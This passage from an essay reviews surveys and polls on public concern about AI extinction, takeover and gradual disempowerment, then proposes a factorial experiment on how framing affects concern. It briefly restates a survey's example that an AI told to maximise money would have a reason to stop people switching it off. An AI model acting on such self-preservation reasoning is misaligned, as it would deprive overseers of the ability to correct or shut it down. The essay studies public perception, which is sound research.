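The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its views were unusual even before Soares spoke. Its median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who go to such a talk may be unusually open to the argument,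 which would exaggerate its effect, or already so convinced that their views can't shift much. Either way, their answers are a poor guide to how someone would react to a headline they came across by accident.

The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some attendees may have felt they ought to report more worry after listening to Soares for an hour, and Soares co-wrote the study. The question combined extinction with disempowerment, as AI Impacts' surveys do.

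### Ceding control and superintelligence

The study that comes closest to comparing the two views is Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published by the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues on a scale from 0 to 4. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" ranked seventh, and superintelligence ranked thirteenth. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control took the top three places, followed by job losses and concentration of power.

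The gap between seventh and thirteenth place may be small. Both issues averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and many neighbouring issues were too close for the survey to separate reliably. The definitions also matter. Participants read that ceding control would leave humans with less agency and less say over the future. That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but the definition doesn't say the loss would be permanent. The definition of superintelligence began by calling it hypothetical, which may have made it seem less worrying.

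About half of the participants, chosen at random, also read a longer description of each issue. The one on superintelligence explained that a system told to make as much money as possible would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. All six of the September news reports left out this step. The longer descriptions raised concern by an average of 0.14 points across the 16 issues, a difference that could be due to chance. Reporters who added the missing step might therefore leave readers better informed without alarming them much more. However, the result for superintelligence alone could be different, and most participants, unlike the newcomers at Harvard, said they already knew at least a moderate amount about AI.

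The longer description of ceding control gave examples such as software that chooses advertisements and recommends videos, so some participants may have been rating their annoyance with apps they already use. Because everyone rated all 16 issues, the survey can show which idea worried people more, but not how reading about one idea changes a person's mind.

### Polls after the September warnings

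Polls taken after Coxon's resignation found widespread concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

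In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Common Dreams combined these three groups in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. However, the largest of the three groups saw a moderate risk, and people who gave that answer may not be afraid.

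A single poll can't show that the coverage caused this concern, because it doesn't show what the same people would have thought if they had never seen the coverage. They may have been reacting to the July break-in itself, to a data centre near their home, to layoffs or to their own experience with chatbots. Editors may also have published more stories about extinction because readers were already worried.

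Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not settle the question either, because people who follow news about AI probably differed from everyone else before September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Polls that repeat a question are more useful because they can at least show a change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the longest comparison.

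| Question | September 2026 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 53% | "Little changed" since March 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 39% | 36% in August 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 61% | 42% in 2023 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 44% | 45% in 2023 |

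General opinion of AI hardly moved during the most intense coverage of extinction so far. The Reuters/Ipsos poll had 1,277 respondents, and a three-point rise between polls of that size could be chance. But the questions that Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos repeated were not about extinction, so fear of it could have grown without affecting the answers.

YouGov asked the right question, but its two results are three years apart. In that time, liberals became much more worried while conservatives did not. The amount of coverage alone can't easily explain this difference, because right-wing outlets had, if anything, given existential risk a slightly larger share of their reporting on AI's harms up to 2024. Political loyalty may explain more of it, since President Trump supports fast development and Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence.

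The polls also bear on the distraction hypothesis. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey which found that, before the September warnings, seven in ten Britons were already worried about AI's economic effects and 57% expected widespread unemployment. In an Associated Press poll released on the same day as Politico's and reported by Common Dreams, about 60% of American voters wanted limits on new data centres. About two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. These results show no sign that talk of extinction is protecting the industry from this kind of opposition, as Lennard feared it would. However, the warnings had been in the news for only a week, and some interviews may have taken place before they spread.

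In a British poll by Opinium, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. The figure depends on people's own accounts of why they changed, and a question that mentions the warnings makes them an easy reason to give. AI companies could check the figure against their records of British customers' usage before and after 8 September.

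### How to compare the two views directly

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read about either a takeover or gradual disempowerment. Hoes and Gilardi compared existential threats with present harms and benefits. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* describes two experiments in Germany that compared an emphasis on AI's risks with an emphasis on progress.

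If a study compared only two articles, one about a takeover and one about gradual job losses, and readers found the takeover more alarming, researchers couldn't tell whether readers were reacting to the speed of the harm or to its permanence. Researchers could instead write four articles, one for each combination of speed and permanence: a market crash, a takeover, temporary job displacement and gradual disempowerment. A control group would read about something other than AI. The four articles would have the same length, style and kind of expert. In both permanent cases, people would survive but never regain control, so the two would differ only in speed.

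Suppose readers then rated their concern out of 10, with these invented results.

| | People recover | People never recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm arrives suddenly** | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| **Harm arrives by degrees** | 5.0 | 5.5 |

Permanence adds 2.0 points when the harm is sudden but only 0.5 when it is gradual. That would mean readers treat a slow loss of control much like ordinary disruption, even when they read that it is permanent. If gradual disempowerment also scored 7.0, readers who had read about it would be as alarmed by it as by a takeover. The lack of public attention to it would then be due more to how rarely the press covers it than to how readers react.

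Participants should also explain the danger in their own words, say who is responsible and choose between remedies. To test whether concern about takeover distracts from other issues, researchers could ask participants to divide 100 points of concern among takeover, loss of influence, job losses, bias and fraud. Unlike with separate ratings, giving more points to takeover would leave fewer for the other issues. Participants could also choose between keeping a small payment and giving it to a group that campaigns on one of these issues. This would measure action more directly than asking which sentence is most compelling.

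To imitate weeks of coverage, half of the participants could read a new article on the same theme every two days for a month, while the other half read only one article. Everyone would answer the questions again at the end of the month.

The experiment would have to be large. The key result is the difference between the two effects of permanence, which is 1.5 points in the invented table (2.0 minus 0.5). Let *d* be the smallest such difference worth detecting, measured in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of people's answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about this many readers for each article:

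n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 31.4 / d²

If *d* is 0.2, each group would need 785 people. Running five groups in both a single-article and a month-long version would take 7,850. If a quarter of the participants dropped out during the month, researchers would have to recruit about 10,500, close to the number in Hoes and Gilardi's three studies combined.

Scheufele and Tewksbury could object that the four articles contain different facts, so the experiment would test the choice of subject as well as the framing. A simpler experiment could isolate the wording by giving everyone the same article about gradual disempowerment, half with the headline "AI could escape human control" and half with "Humans could hand control to AI". Any difference between the two groups in whom they blamed would come from the headline.
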